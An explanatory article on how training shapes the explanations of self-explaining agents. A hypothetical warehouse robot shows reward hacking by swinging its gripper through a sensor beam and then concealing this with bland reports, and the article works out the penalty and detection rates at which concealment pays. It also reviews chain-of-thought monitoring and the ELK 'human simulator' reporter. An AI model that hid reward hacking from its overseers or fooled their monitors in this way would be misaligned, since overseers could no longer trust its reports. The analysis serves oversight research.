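# What training does to the explanations of self-explaining agents

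## What is a self-explaining agent, and how does training reach its explanations?

A self-explaining agent is a single AI system that learns both to choose actions and to explain them in words. It may play a game, drive a car or steer a robot, and its explanation may be a running commentary, a report at the end of a task or an answer to a question. Engineers want such agents because neural networks are hard to inspect. A single action can involve computing with millions of numbers, and an overseer, meaning the person or system that judges the agent by its visible behavior, would much rather read a sentence. How far the overseer should trust that sentence depends on how the agent came to produce it, because training shapes the explanations as well as the actions.

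### An agent without language

Many agents decide what to do without using language. One example is DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) applied to more than 150 tasks, from robot control to the video game Minecraft, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still treats it as representative of its kind. At each moment the agent receives an observation, often a camera image. One network compresses the observation into a short list of numbers, and another combines that list with a running memory of earlier observations and actions. The result is the latent state, a set of numbers that summarises what the agent has observed and what it predicts. None of these numbers is labelled with a word such as "door" or "parcel". A world model, a network that predicts how the agent's surroundings will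 change, uses the latent state and a possible action to predict the next latent state and the reward. A policy turns the latent state into a probability for each available action.

Some agents plan with a world model by simulating several candidate sequences of actions and picking the most promising, as the survey *World Models* (2026) describes. Others, such as DreamerV3, use the world model to train a policy on imagined sequences, and the policy later acts without any search. When DreamerV3 acts in its real environment, it samples from the policy. Someone who wants to know why it turned left can examine only its latent state and its weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes), because it has no rejected plans to compare with the action it took.

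These agents learn by reinforcement learning. The designers define a reward, a number that the agent receives after each step, and training adjusts the weights to make the total large. Hafner and colleagues maximise a discounted total, R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ = 0.997, so a reward a thousand steps away counts for about a twentieth of an immediate one. Another network, the critic, estimates the total to expect from each latent state. When an action leads to more reward than the critic estimated, the training program computes a gradient, the direction in which to change each weight to make that action more likely in that state, and takes a small step in that direction. When the action leads to less, the step goes the other way. By default, these steps alter every weight that helped to produce the action, although designers can block the gradient at a chosen point. The updates depend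 only on the reward, so anything the designers intended but left out of it has no effect.

The example throughout is an imaginary warehouse robot that carries parcels from a conveyor to numbered bays. It earns a point whenever a light sensor at a bay registers a delivery. The robot can earn the point by carrying the parcel to the bay and setting it down, or by taking a shortcut, which is to leave the parcel on the floor and swing its empty gripper through the sensor's beam. The shortcut is quicker, so it earns more points per hour. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. After each run, the robot also produces a sentence about what it did, such as "I carried the parcel to bay 4 and set it down", and a supervisor in the office reads it.

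### How the words connect to the action

The explanation head is the part of the agent's network that turns its internal state into words. Designers can attach it in several ways, and their choice determines how the words and the behaviour can affect each other.

In the most cautious design, the head reads the agent's latent state, but training the head does not change the agent. In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) let an agent explore a simulated room full of coloured objects, rewarding it the first time it visited each one. They attached a small network that took the agent's latent state and a question in English (what shape is the red object?) and produced a one-word answer. They blocked the gradient between the two, so that wrong answers corrected only the answering network. When the agent had also learned to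 predict its future camera images, about 72% of the answers to shape questions were right. With an agent that explored well but had not learned to make such predictions, about 4% were right, which is no better than chance. The researchers also trained a version without the block, so that corrections flowed into the agent. Accuracy on shape questions then reached about 96%, but the average over all types of question rose only from 60% to 63%.

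So a read-only head can report only what the latent state already holds for some other purpose. If the robot's policy works without any number that distinguishes "parcel in the bay" from "beam interrupted", training the head cannot put that difference into the report. The questions in this experiment were also about the room, and reporting that a chair is blue is easier than reporting why the agent walked towards it.

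An explanation head can instead share trained layers with the policy. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, built such an agent for simple game worlds in which the task was to pick the odd one out of a set of objects. A visual encoder feeds a memory, and separate heads use that memory to produce the action and the explanation. The policy never reads the explanation, but training the explanation head changes the memory that both heads depend on. In one experiment, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture during training, so the reward did not depend on which feature the agent used. Some agents learned to produce explanations that mentioned only colour, others only shape or only texture. In the test, a different object was the odd one out for each feature. Agents without explanations leaned towards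 colour, the easiest feature, while agents with explanations followed the feature they had learned to mention more than 85% of the time. There were only three training runs per condition, but the effect is large. In a robot with this design, correcting the reports can change how the robot handles parcels, for better or worse.

The policy can also read the words before it acts. In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) trained such an agent from scratch in a grid world of rooms, keys and locked doors. At every step, a Thought Generator produces a short sentence such as "open red door to explore". An Action Generator reads that sentence, along with the mission and the observations so far, and picks a move. The agent learned from a million synthetic demonstrations by minimising the sum of its word error and its action error, with the word error weighted double. An overseer can step in between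 the sentence and the move, and Hu and Clune report that they could stop unsafe behaviour almost perfectly before the agent carried it out.

An explanation is load-bearing when the agent uses its content to choose its action, so that changing the words changes the action. This wiring allows that but doesn't guarantee it, because Hu and Clune's Action Generator also receives the observations directly and could learn to ignore the sentence. An engineer can test for this by replacing "bay 4" with "bay 7" in the robot's sentence. If the robot still drives to bay 4, the sentence didn't affect its choice. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, list this kind of test among the evaluations they want for language models. If changing the text rarely changes what the model does, the text could be for show.

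Language models supply the best-known case of an agent that reads its own words. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer or action, and the model takes that text back in as it continues. Korbak and colleagues give two grounds for hoping that it reveals something:

- *Necessity.* In a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only by way of the written text, so a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through it.
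- *Propensity.* Models often write their reasoning out even where they could manage without.

Neither ground guarantees monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell from the available evidence what an agent is doing, because the text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. Still, *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a monitor does better in practical settings when it has the chain of thought than when it has only the actions, and that frontier models are generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. The argument from necessity doesn't apply to the robot, because its latent state carries memory from one step to the next without words.

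A translator is a second model, trained separately from the agent, that describes the agent's internal states in words. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) relies on the agent's behaviour alone. Its method gives a language model a record of observed states and actions, plus a short description of the environment, and assumes nothing about the agent's policy, so it can be used on any agent whose behaviour can be recorded. A translator is similar to a read-only head, since neither sends corrections into the agent. The difference is mostly organisational, in that the head is part of the agent and learns within the same project, while a translator can have its own data and training objective.

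### How training gets at the words

The simplest method is imitation, in which people write explanations and the head learns to produce similar ones. Lampinen and colleagues and Hu and Clune used programs instead of people. Lampinen and colleagues' program generated explanations from the rules of the task and the agent's behaviour, while Hu and Clune's translated the internal states of a hand-coded solver into English. Neither set of examples recorded what caused the learning agent's own actions, and it is hard to see how they could have, since nobody had a record of those causes. Lampinen and colleagues define a language explanation as a string that relates a situation, the agent's behaviour and the structure of the task. A sentence can meet that definition and teach the agent a great deal without describing what caused the action.

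Developers can also have a grader, which may be a person, program or model, score the explanation, and add that score to the reward. If a delivery earns r and the grader gives the report a score g, the robot trains on r + λg, where λ sets the weight of the score. The equivalent for language models is process supervision, in which training rewards the reasoning itself, for example for being shorter, using valid steps or containing nothing offensive. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, leaves open whether this is wise. Process supervision may improve safety, and future research might favour it even with some loss of monitorability, which can occur because graded explanations can drift from the truth.

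Training can change an agent's explanations even when only its actions are rewarded, because the two share weights. Each delivery point that the robot earns adjusts layers that the explanation head also uses. Korbak and colleagues describe the equivalent in language models: training final answers to score well with a preference model (a network that predicts which answers people would like) may also alter the reasoning text, because largely the same weights produce both. If the policy reads the words before acting, training can also strengthen whatever words led to a rewarded action. This could not happen in Hu and Clune's agent, because picking words is a discrete step and the gradient of the action error cannot pass back through it. The Thought Generator therefore learned only from the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by treating the words as further actions, which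 is roughly how reasoning models learn their chains of thought. It favours text that helps the model reach a rewarded answer, whether or not a reader would like the text or could follow it. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained only on outcomes drifted away from legible English.

The last route is selection, which involves no gradient. Suppose a team trains ten versions of the robot and ships the one whose reports read best. This favours agreeable reports, as grading would, though choosing one version from ten has a far weaker effect than millions of updates. Korbak and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which developers use a chain-of-thought monitor to find reward hacking, fix the training environment and train again. Over many rounds, this may favour models whose hacking the monitor misses. Selection and grading can also overlap when human raters see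 the reasoning while scoring answers, because their impression of the reasoning affects the scores and a reward model then carries that preference into training. Selection can also help preserve monitorability, since a team that notices it falling can return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from before the decline.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation states what produced the action. A plausible explanation convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) illustrates the difference with a component that learns from human-written justifications and then writes its own for a model's decision after the decision has been made. Its output will tend to be plausible, but nothing in its training makes it faithful. When the robot carries the parcel to bay 4 because the parcel belongs there, and says so,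 its explanation is both faithful and plausible. If it takes the shortcut and gives the same explanation, the explanation is still plausible but is not faithful. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that such an explanation may deceive users into believing that a model follows a rationale it does not follow.

A report can also be accurate about the outcome without explaining what caused it. "The parcel is on the floor beside bay 4" may be true and still leave out what made the gripper swing. A supervisor with a camera can catch the crudest false reports by checking where the parcel ended up, but the camera does not record the cause of the swing.

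Researchers also can't directly observe a language model's decision process, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, so they judge faithfulness through proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary between tasks and models. Plausibility is much easier to measure. Researchers can ask people whether an explanation convinces them or, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes, compare the words a model highlights as its grounds with the words that human annotators highlighted. Perhaps for that reason, most evaluations of language models' self-explanations focus on plausibility, according to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024).

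*Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) describes an agent for text adventure games that points to the stored facts that most influenced its choice of action. People rated its explanations well above those of the comparison systems. The explanations may well have been faithful, given how the agent produced them, but the raters, who were generally unfamiliar with the game environment, could not tell whether they were.

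A grader in training is usually less able than a researcher to check an explanation. It has to score a very large number of explanations with little effort on each, and it normally sees only the explanation and perhaps a log of the run, without a reading of the latent state. In the warehouse, the log comes from the sensor and shows a delivery at bay 4 whether the agent delivered the parcel properly or took the shortcut. The supervisor therefore gives "I carried the parcel to bay 4 and set it down" the same score in both cases.

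## Why would grading an explanation change the words and leave the behaviour?

Once the supervisor's score for the report counts towards the robot's reward, training can raise that score in two ways. It can change what the robot does, so that a true report scores well, or it can change only the report. Simple algebra shows when each change yields more reward.

### What the grade depends on

Training on both the task and the explanation means maximising

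J = E[r + λg(m, e)],

where E stands for the average over many runs, r is the task reward, m is the report, e is whatever evidence the grader has besides the report (here the sensor log), and λ is the weight of the grade. The latent state is not an input to g. It affects the grade only indirectly, because the robot computes both its actions and its words from it.

Now suppose that the robot can attach any report to any behaviour at no cost, and that the log looks the same either way. The highest possible total is then

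max J = (max of r over behaviours) + λ × (max of g over reports).

The behaviour that maximises r is the same for every value of λ, the weight on explanations. Doubling λ doubles the incentive to change the words but adds no incentive to change the behaviour. The grade can influence the behaviour only if some reports are harder to give for some actions than for others, or if the grader has evidence that differs between actions.

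### A worked example

These numbers are invented for illustration. A run of proper work earns the robot 0.6 on average. A run of shortcuts earns 0.9, because the robot fits in more "deliveries". The grader takes off 0.5 when the robot admits the shortcut, but nothing for a truthful report of proper work or a bland report such as "Delivery registered at bay 4".

Before anyone graded the reports, the shortcut earned 0.9 whatever the robot wrote. With grading, the shortcut earns 0.4 if the robot admits it but still earns 0.9 if the report is bland, compared with 0.6 for proper work. The grade penalises only the admission, so taking the shortcut and writing a bland report still earns the most, and training makes such runs more frequent. "Concealment" here means only this effect of training, which doesn't require an intention to deceive.

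Real training may penalize a false report, and someone may check. Let c be the penalty for reporting falsely, d the chance that a check catches a concealed shortcut, and f the further penalty when it does.

| Policy | Return if reports are free and unchecked | Return with costs and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Proper work, truthful report | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, admitted | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, bland report | 0.9 | 0.9 − c − d·f |

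The concealed shortcut remains the best policy as long as 0.9 − c − d·f is above 0.6, or equivalently, c + d·f is below 0.3. With c = 0.1, a 5% chance of detection and a fine of 2, the sum is 0.2, so the concealed shortcut yields 0.7 and proper work yields 0.6. If the chance of detection rises to 15%, the sum is 0.4, the concealed shortcut drops to 0.5, and proper work becomes the best policy.

The 0.3 is the shortcut's advantage over proper work. If the shortcut earned only 0.5 to begin with, the robot would have nothing worth hiding, even if a grader marked down admissions. The problem arises when the task reward favours a behaviour and the grade punishes describing it honestly. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) reports a link between the loss of monitorability in language models and this kind of conflict between the reward on the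 reasoning and the reward on the output.

Economists have long studied c as a lying cost. They start from cheap talk, in which a message costs the sender nothing whether it is true or false. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds a cost for misrepresenting what the sender knows. Senders then inflate their claims, and however high the cost, some with different private information still send the same top messages. Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, makes it costly for senders to move their reports away from a private anchor, such as an analyst's own valuation model. In his model, a small cost can bring communication close to full revelation, but a cost of zero leads back to cheap talk.

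A small c may have less effect on the robot than that suggests. The receiver in these models interprets each message in light of the sender's incentives, so it can discount a predictable exaggeration, but a grader with a fixed scoring rule does not. In the robot's case, a false account can also come with a behaviour that earns more reward, so the same policy still scores highest for any c + d·f below 0.3.

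It also matters whether the cost applies to lying or to deceiving. *Truth and Deception* (2026) separates the two and finds that a higher cost of lying makes the sender's reports less biased, with more complicated effects elsewhere. After a shortcut, the bland report "Delivery registered at bay 4" is true, since the sensor did register one, but it leaves the supervisor believing something false. If training penalises only false statements, c for this report is zero.

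### The race between words and behaviour

With enough time, training would reach the best policy. The robot starts with a different policy, and what it learns first depends on what it already tends to report.

In the earlier case, with no penalty for lying and no checks, the shortcut earns 0.9 − 0.5q on average if the robot admits it with probability q. At q = 0.9 that is 0.45, less than the 0.6 for proper work, so training first pushes the robot away from the shortcut. At q = 0.3 it is 0.75, so training pushes the robot towards the shortcut. The shortcut and proper work earn the same at q = 0.6.

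Meanwhile the words are changing too. If s is the share of runs in which the robot takes the shortcut, the average return is

J = 0.6 + s(0.3 − 0.5q).

The slope of J in q is −0.5s, which is never positive, so training always pushes towards fewer admissions. The slope in s is 0.3 − 0.5q, so training discourages the shortcut when q is above 0.6 and encourages it when q is below 0.6. If q falls below 0.6 while the robot still sometimes takes the shortcut, the robot starts taking it more often again, but now gives a bland report.

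The s in −0.5s can save the behaviour. The robot learns to conceal only from runs in which it takes the shortcut, so the rarer the shortcut becomes, the more slowly the words change. The outcome therefore depends on whether the behaviour or the words change faster. It can be calculated exactly for a simple version in which separate weights control s and q, both learn at the same rate, and the robot starts by taking the shortcut in half its runs. The table gives the shortcut's lowest rate before it starts to rise again, for the penalty of 0.5 and for a much harsher one.

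| Shortcuts admitted at the start | Lowest shortcut rate, penalty 0.5 | Lowest shortcut rate, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | no fall at all | 25% |
| 90% | 18% | about 1 run in 15,000 |
| 95% | 0.6% | practically zero |

In this simple version the shortcut rate never reaches zero, so with unlimited training a robot at any of these starting points would end up taking the shortcut and concealing it. In practice, a robot that takes the shortcut once in 15,000 runs has very few chances to learn to conceal it, and training would normally end before it did. A robot that starts out candid can therefore finish training well behaved, even though concealed shortcuts would have earned more reward.

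However, the result depends on how fast the report learns compared with the action. If the weights behind the report learn ten times as fast as those behind the action, a robot that starts with 95% admissions cuts its shortcuts only to 42%, instead of 0.6%, before they start to rise. It seems plausible that reports often learn faster, because replacing one stock sentence with another is a small change and giving up a well-rewarded way of working may not be.

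Language model training often doesn't credit the words and the behaviour separately. Yan and Hewitt sample eight attempts at each question and subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The difference, called the advantage, scales the update for every token (a word or piece of a word) in that attempt, in both the reasoning and the answer. Suppose the robot learned this way from three runs, with rewards of 0.6 for proper work, 0.4 for an admitted shortcut and 0.9 for a concealed one. The average is about 0.63. The admitted shortcut has an advantage of −0.23, so the update discourages both the swing of the gripper and the admission, regardless of which one lowered the reward. The concealed shortcut has an advantage of +0.27, so the update makes the swing more likely again. Proper work is slightly below average, so it becomes slightly less likely.

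*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses the extreme case of this bundling, in which a model is a mixture of complete, fixed policies and training changes only how often each one appears. The paper proves that every policy with less than the highest expected reward fades out. If the robot starts with 60% proper work, 39% admitted shortcuts and 1% concealed ones, its average return is 0.525. Proper work earns more than that, so its share grows at first, and anyone watching would conclude that the grading had worked. But the theorem implies that this share must later shrink towards zero as the concealed shortcut takes over.

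Barzdukas and colleagues also show that, among policies tied for the highest reward, whichever starts out more common becomes still more common relative to the others. So if c + d·f were exactly 0.3, a robot that mostly did proper work at the start would do even more of it. In their experiments with language models, rewarding a behaviour also made the words that accompanied it more common. They trained a small model to answer as one of two named characters, each of which answered only one type of question, and then rewarded correct answers on one type. The name of the character that answered that type went from appearing in about half of the responses to nearly all of them, although the reward did not depend on names.

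Both of these analyses follow the average update. An actual robot learns from a limited number of sampled runs, so early luck can determine which behaviour it learns. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied this effect in simple choices between options with fixed rewards. It used natural policy gradient, which makes larger updates after rarely chosen options, and varied the baseline, the number subtracted from each reward before an update. With a low baseline, almost any option the agent tries becomes more likely, even a poor one, and the agent then tries it again. When the choice was between rewards of 1 and 0, the agent settled on 0 in 5% to 22% of runs, depending on the step size. With rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, which is close to the robot's situation, it settled on 0.7 in some runs.

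Chung and colleagues treat these runs as failures of optimisation. In the warehouse, though, settling on the second-best option would mean doing proper work, which is what the supervisor wants. But it would be unwise to count on this. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) shows that plain policy gradient almost surely reaches the best option eventually, although some faster variants can settle permanently on a worse one. Chung and colleagues also prove that an agent converges on the best option if it keeps trying every option often enough. Better exploration, which engineers want for other reasons, therefore makes the robot more likely to find the concealed shortcut.

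### When the grade updates only the explanation head

Designers can choose which weights the grade adjusts. Suppose that the task reward trains the policy as before, and the grade trains only the explanation head, with the gradient blocked in between. There are now two separate objectives:

- the policy maximises E[r];
- the explanation head maximises λE[g].

The policy gets 0.9 for the shortcut and 0.6 otherwise, whatever the robot reports, so it learns the shortcut. After a shortcut, the head scores 0.5 lower for an admission than for a bland report, so it learns the bland report. The grade can therefore change only the reports. It no longer matters how quickly they change, because the shortcut keeps its 0.3 advantage even if the robot admits every one. Raising λ to a hundred times its value would make the reports change faster but would not affect how the robot handles the parcels.

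This design protects good behaviour from a bad grader, such as one that prefers reports of dramatic rescues to reports of dull deliveries. However, it also prevents a good grader from improving bad behaviour.

The claim that only the words can change depends on two conditions. First, training on the grade must not change layers that the policy also uses. In Lampinen and colleagues' agent, training the explanations altered a shared memory, which changed the agent's choices. Second, the policy must not take the explanation as input before acting. In a design like Hu and Clune's, where a sentence feeds into the choice of the next move, changing the explanation head changes the policy's input and can change what the robot does, even if every weight in the policy stays fixed.

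The opposite arrangement freezes the explanation head and lets the grade train only the behaviour. If the head keeps reporting 90% of shortcuts, the shortcut earns 0.45 throughout training, and proper work still earns more. That would be an improvement, but only while the frozen head describes the behaviour correctly. Training could still find a new variant of the shortcut that the head describes as a delivery.

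### Does a large enough penalty always work?

Whether raising the penalty far enough would stop every robot from taking the shortcut depends on what the penalty is for.

A penalty for *admitting* the shortcut has no effect on the best policy beyond a certain size. The same structure appears in law enforcement, where Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled people who may confess to a harmful act. A person commits the act only if the benefit is at least as large as the cheaper of two prices: the penalty for confessing, and the fine for concealment multiplied by the chance of an inspection. For the robot, the shortcut pays when

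0.3 > min(0.5, c + d·f).

If c + d·f is 0.2, raising the penalty from 0.5 to 5 or 500 leaves the minimum at 0.2. The harsher penalty only ensures that nobody reads an admission. The objection is partly right during training. A robot that starts out candid may abandon the shortcut before it learns to conceal it, as the column for a penalty of 3 shows. But that depends on how the robot starts out and on stopping the training in time.

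A fine for *concealing* the shortcut can change the best policy, but only if checks catch some of the concealment. The fine has to exceed (0.3 − c)/d, where d is the fraction of concealed shortcuts that checks catch. If c is zero, the fine must be more than 3 when checks catch one concealed shortcut in ten, and more than 30 when they catch one in a hundred. The idea that a larger punishment can make up for a lower chance of being caught comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*. As Kaplow and Shavell restate the argument, an authority can save money by raising the fine and inspecting fewer people, while keeping the expected punishment the same, until the fine reaches the most that an offender can pay.

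A robot has no wealth to exhaust, but some training methods still cap the effect of a fine. GRPO, a common method for training language models, compares several attempts at one task. In its usual form, it divides each attempt's difference from the group's average reward by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose a group has eight runs, four that do the work properly and four that take concealed shortcuts. If no check catches anything, each shortcut scores +1 and each honest run −1. If a check catches one shortcut, that run scores at worst about −2.6, whether the fine is thirty or a million, because a larger fine also increases the spread. With a 1% chance of detection, only about one such group in twenty-five contains a catch, so the average update still favours the shortcut however large the fine. Methods that only subtract the average, such as Yan and Hewitt's, don't have this cap,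 but the fine still has no effect until a shortcut is caught, which at 1% takes a hundred concealed shortcuts on average.

If the check also fines honest runs with probability w, proper work wins only if c + (d − w)·f > 0.3. When the check catches 10% of concealed shortcuts, wrongly fining 2% of honest runs raises the necessary fine from 3 to 3.75. If the check fines honest runs as often as concealed shortcuts, a larger fine doesn't help.

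The detection rate d also changes while the robot learns. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) gives an undetected lie a reward of +2, the truth +1 and a detected lie −1. If every lie were equally likely to be detected, honesty would have the higher expected reward once the detector caught more than a third of lies, because the expected reward for lying, 2 − 3d, would then be below 1. But when the models learned from their own attempts, honesty required either a much better detector or a strong pull towards an honest reference model. This is probably because some lies are harder to detect than others, and training favours those.

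The pull towards a reference model raises c instead of d. The training program subtracts from the reward β times a measure of how far the new model's output has moved from the reference model's. If the reference robot conceals a fraction p of its shortcuts, a robot that conceals all of them loses β × ln(1/p), ignoring any penalty on its actions. With β = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.3 if the reference robot conceals one shortcut in twenty, but only about 0.11 if it conceals one in three. Like the race, this works best for a robot that was honest to begin with, but the penalty lasts for as long as the designers keep the reference in place.

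A penalty permanently improves behaviour when c + d·f exceeds what the shortcut gains and the grade can influence the policy. Meeting that threshold depends mostly on d, which has to come from evidence other than the report, such as a camera over the bay. An overseer with a camera could use it more directly by deducting f for every shortcut it catches, whether or not the agent admits it. Proper work then scores higher than the shortcut once d·f exceeds 0.3, the same threshold as before with c at zero, and nobody has to grade an explanation.

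Reports can still be useful in such a scheme, but only if the penalty for admitting a shortcut is low enough. Kaplow and Shavell recommend setting the penalty for confessing equal to the expected fine for concealment, or slightly below it, so that people who commit the act report it and inspectors can concentrate on everyone else. Suppose that checks bring c + d·f to 0.4. If the penalty for admission is 0.5, proper work earns the most, at 0.6, but any remaining shortcuts come with a bland report, because a concealed shortcut earns 0.5 and an admitted one 0.4. Cutting the penalty to 0.35 raises the reward for an admitted shortcut to 0.55, which is more than concealment earns but still less than proper work.

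If the checks bring c + d·f only to 0.2, no penalty on admission can make proper work the best policy. A penalty of 0.15 would at least make admitting the shortcut (0.75) better than concealing it (0.7). The robot would keep swinging its gripper through the beam, but the supervisor would learn from its reports that the sensor needs replacing.

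## Why would an explainer say what the overseer expects when it has nothing to hide?

Now suppose the robot never takes the shortcut. It carries every parcel to its bay and sets it down, so it would gain nothing by hiding what it does. Its reports can still come to follow the supervisor's beliefs instead of its own latent state, because the grades depend on those beliefs.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the best-known version of this argument. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system uses a world model, called the predictor, to search for actions after which the predicted camera video looks good to people. Some of those actions might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To predict the video, the predictor must represent that picture, but the people judging the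 video see only a diamond. The designers therefore add a "reporter", which is effectively an explanation head. It reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

People can train the reporter only on situations that they understand. The report pictures both the predictor's model of the world and a person's as a Bayes net, a set of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the variables that feed into it. Two quite different reporters could then do well in training:

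- A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the person's. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in the room, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and answers from that.
- A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

The translator and the simulator give the same answer whenever the video leads people to the right conclusion. When the video misleads people, the translator still answers from the predictor's state, while the simulator gives the mistaken human answer. The translator can also be wrong if the predictor is wrong about the room, but it still reports the predictor's state faithfully.

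### Five mistaken grades in a hundred

Suppose the warehouse robot works properly on 100 runs, and each time graders check its answer to where the parcel is. On 95 runs the parcel is in the bay. On the other five, the parcel trips the light sensor and then slides off the back of the shelf, out of sight. The robot's gripper detects the shelf tipping, so its latent state registers the fall. The graders have only the sensor log, which shows an ordinary delivery, so they mark "in the bay" as correct on all 100 runs.

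A direct translator reports the five falls and scores 95 out of 100, while a human simulator reports 100 deliveries and scores 100. If the reports were graded against where the parcels really are, the scores would be reversed. The two reports differ only on the runs where the graders are mistaken, so the simulator gains every mark that separates them. Collecting more grades of the same kind widens the gap, to 50,000 marks over a million runs.

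The mistakes do have to be predictable. If a grader simply presses the wrong button on five runs, a simulator cannot foresee which five, and both reporters score 95. If three of the mistakes follow from the sensor log and two are slips, the simulator scores 98 and the translator 95. This is why Christiano and colleagues worry about systematic errors in particular. They suggest several ways to reduce them:

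- count an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that some other answer is clearly better;
- train a second model to point out how the person might be mistaken;
- find the few examples that most affect the reporter's behaviour, and check those again.

The tolerable error rate depends on how quickly a translator can be learned. If 10,000 examples are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable. In the warehouse, the first measure does little by itself, because a grader who sees a clean log is confident. The second might help if the critic pointed out that the sensor cannot detect what happens after the beam.

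Suppose these measures work and the five runs drop out of the training set. The simulator and the translator now both get full marks on the remaining 95, so the simulator no longer has an advantage, and the robot learns whichever reporter is easier for training to find. Christiano and colleagues regard this tie as the more fundamental problem, and most of their report is about how to break it.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers questions about plain facts, such as where a diamond is. Graders can rarely check why an agent acted as it did, so their grades on that question could easily be wrong far more than 5% of the time. An explainer that simulates the grader would match all the predictable mistakes.

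A human simulator, like concealment of the shortcut, can arise without any intention to deceive. Training rewards predicting labels that a person wrote, and simulating that person is a good way to predict them. The robot may have no representation of "lying" or of the supervisor as someone to mislead. The result can still be dangerous if designers choose the agent's actions partly by the reporter's descriptions of them. A simulator will rate highly any plan that would fool a person, so a search for highly rated plans will tend to find such plans.

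### Can training favour the translator?

Christiano and colleagues set up their research as a game. One player proposes a training method, and the other looks for a conceivable world in which that method produces a bad reporter. Even one unlikely world defeats the proposal, because the aim is a method that works however the predictor represents things. Their counterexamples are therefore reasons not to rely on a method, but they don't show that it would usually fail.

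Some proposals change who supplies the answers. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results. Suppose there are a hundred software flaws a person could exploit, and the operator uses number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong. But a reporter that simulates an unusually thorough person, who checks all hundred, gets it right. That reporter fails only when the AI system later uses a flaw that no human could have thought of.

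AI assistants could teach people about such flaws, but training might put knowledge into the predictor with far fewer resources than any assistant would need to help people understand it. The reporter could then simulate the best-informed person those resources can produce. A more speculative idea is to search directly for the model of the world that would let people predict best, and have them adopt it. In the worst case, though, that model has no variable for "diamond", and people who reason with it can label only the video.

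The remaining proposals add a penalty that should fall more heavily on the simulator. The simplest penalises size. A simulator has to contain a model of how people understand the world, while a translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts. The penalty favours the translator as long as the dictionary is smaller than the model of human understanding, but the dictionary can grow with the predictor while that model stays the same size.

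The report illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The predictor tracks cells, while the imagined people see only rough counts and think in terms of objects that drift or flicker. A translator has to store the full pattern of cells for every kind of object, while a simulator needs only each object's behavior, such as "moves diagonally", which takes less space to store when the object is large enough.

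Limiting computing time seems more promising, since a simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, while a translator may be able to look the answer up. The limit fails if the training questions are easy enough for the human model to answer with little computation and the predictor's state is enormous. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones because well-chosen hard questions might overcome it.

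Designers could also penalize a reporter for relying on late parts of the predictor's computation, because the predicted video comes last and a reporter that waits for it is suspect. But a robber might first rig the camera, then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people will believe the diamond is safe, and it may take much more computation to find out whether the robber takes it. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it can tell either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is would therefore be faster than an honest one.

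A simulator also works with almost any predictor that outputs a video, whereas a dictionary works with only one, so designers could penalise reporters that work with many predictors. But a simulator can avoid the penalty by checking a few details of the predictor and outputting nonsense if they differ from the expected ones.

The last of the main proposals compares answers across many situations. When the diamond looks safe, a simulator infers that either the vault stopped the robber or someone tampered with the camera. Either explanation makes the other less necessary, so over many cases its reports of safety and of tampering are more mutually exclusive than the real events. People could look for that pattern, but a more elaborate simulator could adjust its answers to remove whatever patterns they look for. According to the report, this last argument is far from conclusive.

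The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") cover 197 further proposals that outsiders submitted to a contest in early 2022. Many of them rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state even when the video stays the same. A simulator can satisfy this by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

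Other entrants proposed starting with a simple predictor, for which translation is easy, and updating the reporter in small steps as the predictor grows. This resembles the hope that a robot that starts out candid will stay candid. The approach could fail when the predictor acquires a second, very different way of predicting, for example when it begins to track objects as well as cells. The reporter would then need to learn a completely new translation, and adding a simulator for the new part may be simpler.

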